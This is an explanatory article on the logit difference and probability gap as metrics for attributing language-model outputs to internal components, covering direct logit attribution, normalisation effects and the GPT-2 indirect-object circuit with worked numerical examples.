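# Logit difference and probability gap as metrics for attributing model behaviour to internal components

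## From internal components to token probabilities

The logit difference and the probability gap both measure how strongly a language model favours one possible next token over another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use them to work out which parts of a model produced a given answer. They alter or isolate one part, see how much the measure changes, and attribute the change to that part. The result therefore depends on the measure as well as on the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, for the same interventions on GPT-2 XL, the last token of a fact's subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

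Both measures come out of the last few steps of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for the models they studied. To produce a longer text, the model adds one token to the sequence and runs again. The attribution work described here usually tries to explain why one token received a higher probability than another in a single run.

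The model represents each position in the text with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention layer uses several attention heads in parallel to bring in information from other positions. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector.

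Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Their own analysis covered attention-only models of at most two layers and left normalisation aside, but the sum holds for full-sized models too. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, write it out for the usual design, with attention and MLP layers in turn. For a model with n layers, the stream at the last position ends up as

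```
h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)
```

where e is the embedding, a₁ is the output of the first attention layer, m₁ is the output of the first MLP layer, and so on. Each attention output is in turn a sum over heads. So a researcher can take an attention head, a whole attention layer or an MLP layer as one component, meaning a unit that adds one vector to the stream.

The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. Each component computes its output from the current state of the residual stream, so changing an early component also changes what later ones add. A later component can also cancel what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this to clear space in the stream, reading what another layer wrote and adding its negative.

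### Normalisation, unembedding and softmax

Three operations turn the finished stream h into probabilities.

The final normalisation comes first, and it rescales the stream to a standard size. In the version called RMSNorm, it divides h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

```
z = γ ⊙ h / r,     r = ‖h‖ / √d
```

Here d is the number of entries, ‖h‖ is the vector's length, γ is the list of learned weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling every entry of h doubles r and leaves z unchanged. The older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed dropping that subtraction, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm worked only because of the rescaling. Most open-weight language models released since 2023 follow this proposal, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026)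 lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among them.

Next comes the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector u(t) for each token t in the vocabulary. The token's raw score, its logit, is the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream:

```
logit(t) = u(t) · z
```

A token's logit is high when z has a large dot product with that token's vector. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so if r is held fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes out this decomposition.

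The softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which gives every token a positive weight, and divides by the total weight of the vocabulary:

```
P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)),  summed over every token s
```

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its softmax weight by e, about 2.72. The resulting change in its probability also depends on the other tokens' weights, because the softmax divides each token's weight by the sum over the whole vocabulary.

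Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because each exponentiated logit and their total are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. A single logit therefore has no fixed zero point, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A logit of 9 could belong to a near-certain answer or a very unlikely one, depending on the other logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removes the shared part of the logits before its analysis, since that part cannot affect a prediction.

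### The logit difference and the probability gap

Subtracting one logit from another gets rid of the arbitrary baseline. The logit difference is

```
Δ = logit(correct) − logit(comparison)
```

and the comparison token is usually the wrong answer that the researcher most wants to rule out. The logit difference also has a direct reading in terms of probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log P(t) = logit(t) − K, where K is the logarithm of the total weight and is the same for every token. Subtract one log-probability from another and K drops out:

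```
Δ = log P(correct) − log P(comparison) = log [ P(correct) / P(comparison) ]
```

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) uses the fact that the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals their logit difference. Some companies that keep their models closed still let customers see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, so an outsider can compute the logit difference between two of those tokens without seeing the logits. Dividing that difference among components still requires access to the model's internals.

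The logit difference determines the ratio of the two probabilities but not their size. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 in favour of the correct name on a task where a model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. A difference of 3.5 corresponds to a probability ratio of e^3.5, or roughly 33 to 1. Probabilities of 0.66 and 0.02 have that ratio, and so do 0.033 and 0.001, though in the second case the model would almost always write something other than either name.

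The probability gap separates those two cases:

```
G = P(correct) − P(comparison)
```

The probability gap is 0.64 in the first case and 0.032 in the second. One reason to use it is its fixed scale: it always lies between −1 and 1, whereas a logit difference is unbounded. Wiegreffe and colleagues report probabilities alongside logits partly because the absolute size of logits differs between models, which makes raw scores hard to compare. A probability also shows how the answer tokens compare with the rest of the vocabulary.

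For a single pair of tokens, the two metrics always have the same sign because softmax preserves the order of the logits. Their signs can differ when the researcher uses several comparison tokens and subtracts their mean logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 5 and two comparison tokens have logits of 6 and 0. The mean of the comparison logits is 3, so the logit difference is +2, even though the model's top answer is the incorrect token with a logit of 6.

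*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies why models miscount letters. Its logit difference compares the logit of the correct count with the mean logit of two wrong ones. Its probability gap is the observed answer's probability minus the correct answer's. This has the opposite sign to the gap defined above, so a large positive value means the correct answer is much less probable than the observed one.

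### Why accuracy cannot give partial credit

Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct token the highest probability, is a simpler measure and the one most users care about. It is seriously limited as a tool for attribution because it can take only two values on any one prompt.

Suppose five attention heads each add 1 to the correct token's logit, for a total of 5, and nothing else affects it. If the highest logit among the other tokens is fixed at 4.5, removing any one head lowers the correct token's logit to 4, and the model gets the answer wrong. Measured by accuracy, each head then gets full credit for the answer. If the highest competing logit is 3.5 instead, the model still answers correctly after any one head is removed, so none of the heads gets credit. The heads contribute the same amount in both cases, and the logit difference reflects this because it falls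 by 1 whenever one head is removed.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many components usually contribute to an answer without any one being decisive. A metric that scores each prompt only as right or wrong can therefore miss an important component, or give all the credit to the one that happened to change the answer from wrong to right. Their example is GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch one layer after another, the rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15, when its logit overtakes the last competitors, but it does not respond to the other changes, which continuous metrics also show.

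Averaging over many prompts reduces the problem but does not remove it. A component's effect on average accuracy depends on how many prompts were already close to a tie, so a component that greatly shifts the logit difference on every prompt may flip few answers if few were close. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* likewise favours a logit-difference score over a count of flipped predictions for judging whether an intervention worked.

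Accuracy can also hide the kind of error a model makes. Datta and colleagues tested models on 10,000 letter-counting prompts whose correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. The Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly answered "1" whatever the word, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts. Both patterns give an accuracy of about one third on a balanced set, even though a fixed bias towards one token and near-random guessing presumably have different causes inside the network.

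Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy well suited to confirming a finished hypothesis, when the researcher already has a set of components and wants to know whether it gets the answers right. Using accuracy to find those components is more problematic.

### A toy model that miscounts

A small invented example will serve for the calculations in later sections. The prompt asks how many p's there are in "apple". The correct token is "2", and the rival is "1", the answer that the Qwen and Gemma models fell back on. Three components, A, B and C, act one after another and add fixed amounts to the two logits:

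| | Added to "2" (correct) | Added to "1" (rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting logit | 0 | 0 |
| Component A | 3 | 2 |
| Component B | 6 | 6 |
| Component C | 0 | 3 |
| Final logit | 9 | 11 |

All the other tokens in the vocabulary have a fixed combined weight of e^6, about 403. The toy model leaves out the final normalisation, and its components do not interact. These simplifications let readers check every number in the table by hand.

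At the start, "2" and "1" each have a weight of 1, against 403 for all other tokens combined, so each has a probability of about 0.0025. At the end, "2" has a weight of e^9, about 8,103, and "1" has a weight of e^11, about 59,874. Dividing by the total weight of all tokens, about 68,381, gives "2" a probability of 0.12 and "1" a probability of 0.88, with less than 0.01 left for the rest of the vocabulary. The model answers "1", with a logit difference of 9 − 11 = −2 and a probability gap of about −0.76.

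Accuracy is little help here. Removing A, for instance, changes the final logits to 6 and 9. The model still gets this prompt wrong, so its accuracy stays at zero and A appears to have played no part, even though it is the only one of the three that adds more to "2" than to "1".

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied models that miscount how often a word repeats in a list, and traced the failure to an MLP block about nine-tenths of the way through the network. The correct count was still readable from the residual stream at the layers where the wrong answer formed, and disabling the block changed the wrong output.

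In the toy example, component C is the most obvious cause of the error because it adds only to the wrong token's logit. Component B adds twice as much as C to the wrong token's logit, and raises the right token's logit equally. Whether B gets any credit or blame for the error depends on whether its effect is measured in logits or in probabilities.

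## Dividing a logit difference among components

In logits, component B of the toy model gets a credit of 0 because it adds 6 to both answers. Component A adds 3 to "2" and 2 to "1", a credit of +1. Component C adds 3 to "1" and nothing to "2", a credit of −3. The credits sum to −2, the toy model's final logit difference, so they fully account for how much it favours "1" over "2".

Reading credits from a table works only because the toy components add directly to the logits. A real component adds a vector to the residual stream, so a researcher has to calculate how much that vector changed the difference between the two logits. Direct logit attribution does this with a few lines of algebra.

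### From vectors to credits

Both logits are dot products with the same normalised stream z, so subtracting one from the other leaves a single dot product:

```
Δ = u(correct) · z − u(comparison) · z = v · z,     v = u(correct) − u(comparison)
```

The vector v, which Chlenski and colleagues call the readout direction, is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. The further z extends along v, the more the model favours the correct token over the comparison token.

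The normalised stream is γ ⊙ h / r, and h is the sum of everything that the components wrote. Let xᵢ be the vector from component i, and count the embedding as one of the terms. Then

```
Δ = v · (γ ⊙ h) / r = Σ credit(i),     credit(i) = v · (γ ⊙ xᵢ) / r
```

To find a component's contribution to the logit difference, a researcher multiplies its output by the learned weights γ, takes the dot product with v, and divides by r, the root mean square of the final residual stream in that run.

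For example, suppose the stream has only two entries, the correct token's unembedding vector is (3, 1), the comparison token's is (1, 2), and every learned weight is 1. Then v is (2, −1).

| | Vector added | Dot product with v | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Attention head | (4, −2) | 10 | 2.0 |
| MLP layer | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 13 | 2.6 |

The finished stream is (7, 1), so r is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, and each credit is the dot product divided by 5. Computing the two logits separately gives 4.4 and 1.8, which also differ by 2.6. The MLP layer's vector is more than half as long as the attention head's but gets only a fifth of the credit, because it lies at a wide angle to v.

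LayerNorm requires two adjustments. It subtracts the mean of the entries, so the researcher subtracts each component's own mean before taking the dot product. It also usually adds a learned bias vector at the end. The bias contributes a fixed amount to the logit difference, which can be large enough to matter, and the researcher counts it separately because it belongs to no component. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, reports that the final bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to that of "Mary", whatever the prompt.

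The credits add up exactly to the logit difference on the run where r was measured. They do not exactly predict the effect of removing a component, because doing so would also change r.

Some researchers leave out r. For example, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states its attribution formula "ignoring layer normalization". Leaving out r doesn't change the ranking of components at one position in one run, because r divides all their credits by the same positive number. Comparing credits between prompts is less reliable without r, because r differs from run to run. This problem does not arise in a model without normalisation, such as the one-layer transformer that Adhikari (2025) trained from scratch in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*.

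An attention head's credit can be divided further, by position, because the head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this to trace logit differences back to individual words. They tested the method on sentences where the correct choice depends grammatically on a particular earlier word, and on a task about names. On GPT-2 small, it identified the relevant words more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words from the input. This is some evidence that the credits reflect what the model relies on, although the test assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant words.

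Zeng and colleagues used the finer division to look for heads through which a user's text contributed more to the next token's logit than a conflicting system instruction did. They then strengthened the instruction's contribution in those heads and weakened the user's. In one set of tests, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. The researchers attributed a single logit rather than a difference, which suited a comparison of two sources of support for the same token.

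### Log-odds and cross-entropy

Since the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, a credit of c multiplies that ratio by e^c. In the toy model, A multiplies the odds of "2" against "1" by about 2.72, B leaves them unchanged, and C multiplies them by about 0.05. The resulting odds are 0.135, or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

Researchers often call the logit difference the log-odds for this reason. Strictly, the odds of an answer compare its probability with that of everything else, so the name fits exactly only if the model has to choose between the two tokens. In that case the correct token's probability is

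```
P(correct, given one of the two) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))
```

For the toy model, this gives 0.12. That matches the probability of "2" over the whole vocabulary to two decimal places, because the other tokens have a combined probability of less than 0.01.

The logit difference is also a difference in cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the next token in the training text is t, the loss is −log P(t), so

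```
Δ = loss(comparison) − loss(correct)
```

The toy model would incur a loss of 2.13 if the text continued with "2" and 0.13 if it continued with "1". The second loss minus the first is −2, so a credit is in the same units as the training loss. Training does not target the logit difference itself, because the loss on a prompt depends on the correct token's probability against the whole vocabulary. A component can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the logits of tokens that the researcher never compared.

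All of this holds for a single next token. For longer answers, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the difference in log-probability is a simple projection of the final hidden state only where the two answers first diverge. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, each with its own residual stream. Researchers who use direct logit attribution therefore tend to choose tasks with one-token answers.

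### Adding up evidence

Log-odds are a natural scale for combining evidence because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and one clue is four times as likely under the first answer as under the second. By Bayes' rule, this clue multiplies the odds of the first answer by 4. A second, independent clue that is half as likely under the first answer multiplies them by 0.5, for final odds of 2 to 1. In natural logarithms, the two clues contribute 1.39 and −0.69, which sum to 0.69 after rounding. If the odds had started at 99 to 1, the first clue would still contribute 1.39, but it would raise the probability of the first answer by less than one percentage point instead of thirty.

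Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that a transformer component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but cannot easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points. They imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that has already occurred twice. Its effect on the logit difference is the same whatever the other components do, but its effect on probability depends on what the other components contribute to the logits. They concede that the argument fails for a component whose output depends on the existing logit difference.

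Softmax gives every transformer additive log-odds, even one with random weights, so additivity doesn't show that a model reasons in a Bayesian way. For the credits to be Bayesian evidence, each would have to match how much more likely the component's input is under one answer than the other, and the model would have to avoid counting the same clue twice. If three heads read the same word and each adds to the logit of the same answer, their credits add up as though they came from three separate clues. Training may have scaled the heads so that the total is right, but we can't tell from the sum alone.

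An experiment on prompts shows that additive log-odds can coexist with a bias. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, put 31,824 queries to an 8-billion-parameter model, each asking it to judge a claim after reading messages from both sides. Its judgements closely followed a logistic function of a weighted sum of the messages, so the messages' effects added up in log-odds. But each message counted for less as their number grew, which is consistent with Bayesian updating only if the messages overlapped. The model's leaning before it read any messages also depended on what the claim asserted rather than on whether it was true. The experiment measured the influence of messages rather than components, but additive contributions from components can also coexist with a bias.

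### Indirect object identification

The standard example of a logit difference comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural mistake is "John", the subject. The prompts combined 15 templates with 100 single-token first names. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

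GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and researchers label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from zero. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that acted directly on the output. They ran the model on a normal prompt, held the other heads fixed, and replaced what one head sent towards the output with what it had produced on a prompt containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been supporting the right name. This method differs slightly from direct logit attribution because the MLP layers and the normalisation could respond to the change.

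Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect:

| Heads | Name | Role | Direct effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover heads | Attend to the right name and copy it to the output | Raise it |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and write against them | Lower it |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject | Little; they work through the name movers |

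Wang and colleagues also checked whether the name movers copy names in general. They simulated each head attending fully to a name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. For all three name movers, the name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the output reversed, the negative name movers scored 98% on the same test, compared with 12% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later classified heads from their weights, and identified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing name copying.

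Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, reran the task with direct logit attribution and found the same pattern. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most in favour of the right name, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 most against it. Layer 9 made the largest positive contribution of any layer, while layers 10 and 11 were negative overall. Layer 10 contains a name mover and a negative name mover that more than offsets it, but the layer total doesn't show these opposing effects.

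Florencio and Barton suggest that the negative heads may reflect overfitting. Wang and colleagues speculate instead that the heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. Under both explanations, the heads would receive negative credit on prompts that the model gets right, so the credits are not evidence for one over the other.

The S-inhibition heads show a more basic limit of the method. Direct logit attribution measures what a component writes directly to the output, but these heads act mostly by changing what other heads write. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5 that blurs this distinction by describing them as suppressing the subject's logit. In Wang and colleagues' account, they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. Their effect on the output is still large. When Wang and colleagues replaced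 these heads' outputs with ones carrying the opposite information about which name was repeated and where, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

The same experiment provides a rare measurement of how two clues combine. The S-inhibition heads carry information about the position of the subject's first occurrence and about which name it is. Wang and colleagues reversed or scrambled these separately and found that the resulting logit differences were close to the sum of two terms, about plus or minus 2.31 for the position and about 0.99 for the name. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. The effects were therefore roughly additive on the log-odds scale, although the algebra does not guarantee this for clues that act through the attention of later heads.

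A large direct credit also does not mean that the model depends on the component. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. The negative heads counted less against the right name, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to count in its favour. The original credits describe the undisturbed run correctly, but they do not show this compensation.

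Researchers still use the task and its metric. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applied them to EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model that chose the right name 99.9% of the time. Accuracy could hardly increase further, so the study measured the logit difference, which was 5.26, and could still identify which heads increased it.

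### Choosing the comparison token

Dividing a logit difference among components explains why the model prefers one token to another, and the choice of comparison token determines which preference is explained. In the TransformerLens tutorial, for the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", GPT-2 small assigns logits of 18.09 to "Mary", 15.38 to "the" and 15.35 to "John". "Mary" leads "the" by 2.71 and "John" by 2.74, but these nearly equal differences concern different decisions. Comparing "Mary" with "John" cancels whatever makes the model expect a name and leaves only the choice between the two names. If the comparison token is "the", the difference includes the decision to write a name rather than start a phrase such as "the shopkeeper".

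The credits in the toy example change just as much. Suppose the comparison token has a logit of 0 and none of the three components adds anything to it. The credits become +3 for A, +6 for B and 0 for C, for a total of +9. B now ranks as the most important component, and C gets no credit even though it caused the wrong answer.

Comparing a well-chosen pair of tokens can isolate a decision even when the model is unlikely to write either one. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, GPT-2 small follows "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" at a probability of 2.2% and "have" at 0.1%. The logit difference of 3.1 measures how strongly the model prefers the singular verb, and the contributions to it come mainly from the word "report". The other 97.7% of the probability is on other continuations, which have no bearing on whether the subject is singular.

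Comparing only two names leaves out every other token the model could predict. In Wang and colleagues' study, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong name on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same kind of task. Much of the gap between 79.7% and 99.3% probably comes from prompts where a third token had a higher logit than both names, though the two studies may also have used different prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the subject once more, the average logit difference rose only slightly, from 3.55 to 3.64, while the right name's average probability rose from 49% to 59%. The extra sentence most likely took probability away from words other than the two names.

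The logit difference also includes any fixed preference between the two tokens, such as the final bias towards "John". Researchers usually correct for this by running each prompt twice, with the names swapped the second time. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the logit difference is 1.72 when "Dan" is the right answer and "Sid" the wrong one, and 5.28 when they are swapped. Suppose a fixed preference for "Sid" lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount. That amount is then about 1.78, and it cancels in the average, leaving 3.50 for the model's ability to tell the names apart.

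Exchanging the names does not show whether a component raised the right token's logit or lowered the wrong one's. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative mover head in GPT-2 medium that helps the model by lowering the subject's logit. The negative heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance because they lower the right name's logit. All of these heads suppress a name, but their contributions to the logit difference have opposite signs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits or log-probabilities as well.

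When a task has several plausible wrong answers, researchers sometimes subtract their mean logit from the correct token's logit, as Datta and colleagues did for letter counts. The vector v is then the correct token's unembedding vector minus the average of the wrong tokens' vectors, and the credits still sum to the total. Because the total is the mean of the separate differences, it can be positive even when the model answers wrongly. For example, if the correct token's logit is 2 and the wrong tokens' logits are 3 and 0, the differences are −1 and +2, which average +0.5.

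Averaging distorts the credits in the same way. A component that lowers the weak rival's logit from 0 to −2 raises the averaged difference by 1, as much as a component that lowers the strong rival's logit from 3 to 1, but only the second changes the answer. Comparing the correct token with the strongest rival alone would avoid this, but the strongest rival can change from prompt to prompt, and v would change with it. It is safer to report the credits against each rival separately, since readers can still take the mean to recover the averaged credits.

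## Where the logit difference stops being linear

The logit difference is linear in the normalised residual stream z. It equals v · z, so adding a given vector to z changes it by the same amount whatever z already contains. It is not linear in the raw stream h, because

```
Δ = v · (γ ⊙ h) / r,     r = ‖h‖ / √d
```

and every component's output affects r. Direct logit attribution holds r fixed at its value from the run under study, so a component's credit can differ from the change that its output made to Δ.

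### When a component changes the scale

Suppose r is 1 and Δ is 4 when a late component adds a vector x to the stream. The vector adds nothing along the answer direction (v · (γ ⊙ x) = 0), but it doubles r. (A vector perpendicular to the stream would have to be about 1.7 times as long as the stream to do this.) Doubling r halves Δ to 2. With only two possible tokens, the correct token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Direct logit attribution gives the late component a credit of 0. The earlier components' credits sum to 2 instead of 4, and the list of credits doesn't show that the late component halved them.

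If every other component's output stays as it was, the true effect of one component on the logit difference is

```
effect = credit + Δ′ × (r′ / r − 1)
```

where Δ′ and r′ are the logit difference and the scale without that component. Chlenski and colleagues derive an equivalent split for changes to a prompt. In the example, the effect is 0 + 4 × (0.5 − 1) = −2.

With RMSNorm, a change of scale multiplies every logit by the same positive factor, so it can change the model's confidence but not which token ranks first. The final LayerNorm, however, adds a bias after dividing by r, so the size of that bias does not depend on r. If a large r shrinks everything else, a fixed bias, such as GPT-2 small's bias toward "John" over "Mary", could determine which token ranks first when the logits are close.

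A component that changes both the direction and the length of the stream can even get a credit with the wrong sign. This happens in the earlier two-entry example, where v was (2, −1):

| | Vector added | Credit with r fixed | Δ with it minus Δ without it | Change in Δ when added in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| Attention head | (4, −2) | 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.05 |
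| MLP layer | (2, 2) | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 2.6 | 0.92 | 2.60 |

The MLP layer's credit is 0.4, yet removing the layer would raise the logit difference from 2.6 to 3.05. Its vector adds a little along v, but it also raises r from 3.6 to 5, which lowers the logit difference by 0.85.

A two-entry stream exaggerates the problem, because a vector added to it has few possible directions and is likely to change its length a lot. Real streams have hundreds or thousands of entries, and one component usually supplies a small part of the total. Adding a vector a quarter as long as the stream raises r by about 3% if the two are perpendicular and by 25% if they point the same way.

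### How large the error is in practice

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) measured how normalisation affects attribution in VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers that are not transformers. It attributed the logit of one class, such as "playing tennis", rather than a logit difference. But the last steps are the same as in a language model with RMSNorm. The model divides the residual stream by its root mean square and then takes a dot product.

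Attribution with r fixed uses the direction w, which is the class's readout vector multiplied entry by entry by γ. The direction in which a small change to the stream raises the logit fastest is different:

```
gradient = (w − (w · ĥ) ĥ) / r
```

Here ĥ is the stream scaled to a length of 1. The formula subtracts the part of w that lies along the stream, because adding more of the stream to itself only makes it longer, and the normalisation cancels that. Trędowicz and colleagues found that this part made up 32–44% of the readout direction. Without the subtraction, a component that only lengthened the stream would therefore receive credit even though it had not changed the logit.

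The same algebra applies to a logit difference. Ignoring any bias, the part of the answer direction along the stream has length |Δ| / √d. This length is zero when the two tokens tie and grows with the gap between their logits, so for small changes the fixed-scale approximation is most accurate near a tie.

Using the gradient instead of w would not give a usable division of Δ. In the two-entry example, the gradient credits are −0.22 for the embedding, 0.65 for the head and −0.43 for the MLP layer, which sum to zero. Gradient credits always sum to zero under RMSNorm, because scaling the whole stream leaves Δ unchanged. A gradient also describes only very small changes, but in VideoMamba a typical block (the counterpart of a transformer layer) moved the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%.

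*READ* therefore averages the gradient along the path that the stream takes as a block adds its output. The dot product of this average with the block's output equals the change in the logit from just before the block to just after it, with the final normalisation applied at both points. The last column of the table above gives these changes for the two-entry example, counting the embedding's 1.00 as the starting value. They sum to 2.6, as the fixed-scale credits do, but they also show that the MLP layer lowered the logit difference. Subtracting the value before each block from the value after it would give the same totals, but the averaged gradient is a single direction, so a researcher can also use it to divide a block's change among the parts of its output. A drawback is that a block's credit depends on what earlier blocks have written.

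To compare the methods, Trędowicz and colleagues ranked regions of each video by credit, then measured how fast the model's score for the class rose as they restored the highest-ranked regions and fell as they masked them. On 2,000 clips from each of two datasets, replacing the fixed direction with the path average improved the combined measure from 0.348 to 0.364 on one and from 0.396 to 0.433 on the other. When they ranked whole frames instead of regions, the path average helped on only one of the datasets. Even for regions, correcting about a third or more of the readout direction improved the combined measure by less than 10%, so fixed-scale credits may get the sizes wrong more often than they get the order badly wrong.

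Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no prompts given to open Qwen and Llama language models, and split the resulting change in logit difference into a direct term and a rescaling term. The rescaling term was 6.0–16.2% as large as the direct term, and the two had opposite signs about half the time. The error from ignoring the rescaling term was therefore fairly small and had no consistent direction. However, deleting a sentence changes the output of many components at once, so these figures are only a rough guide to the error for a single attention head or MLP layer.

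### Neurons that act through the scale

An average error of this size could still hide a few components that act mainly by changing r. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes such a group, called entropy neurons, in GPT-2 small and in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B. These neurons raise or lower the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens.

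Entropy neurons write mostly into the unembedding's effective null space, the set of directions that the unembedding maps to almost no change in any token's logit. A vector in this space gets close to zero credit whichever comparison token the researcher chooses, but it still adds to the length of the residual stream. The study computed the share of each neuron's output weight vector that lies in this space, and the neurons with the largest shares also had the largest effects through LayerNorm.

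These neurons are close to a real example of the hypothetical component that halved a logit difference without being credited with any of the change. They change the model's confidence but not its predicted token, so measuring accuracy would not reveal them either. A researcher could detect one by switching it off and measuring the logit difference again.

Another option is to study a model without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gradually removes LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL, during fine-tuning. Its experiments include direct logit attribution and an analysis of confidence neurons. Without the final normalisation, the stream is not divided by r, so a component's credit is exactly what its own vector added to the logit difference. Entropy neurons would also lose the route by which they affect the output. But fine-tuning changes the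 model's weights, so its components may not work exactly as they did in the original.

### Direct and total effects

Even without the normalisation, a component's credit would not predict what happens when a researcher disables the component. The credit measures only the direct effect, which is how much the logit difference would change if the component's vector were missing from the final sum and all other outputs stayed the same. The total effect is how much the logit difference changes when the researcher disables the component during the run, so that later components compute their outputs from the altered stream. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small have small direct effects but large total effects because they act through the name movers.

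Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the two routes separately. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. Their metric was a probability gap, calculated as the combined probability of the tokens for later years minus that of the tokens for the start year and all earlier ones. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts.

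To test an MLP layer, they replaced its output with what it produced when the start year ended in 01, which should make the layer favour almost every year. They first made the replacement only on the layer's route to the logits, and then only on its routes through later MLP layers. The gap fell by these amounts:

| | Direct route only | Through later MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
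| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Its only route | None |

A ranking by direct effect would put MLP 8 well below MLP 10, even though most of MLP 8's contribution passes through later layers. The two columns are also changes in probability, so a researcher cannot add them to get a total effect as if they were log-odds.

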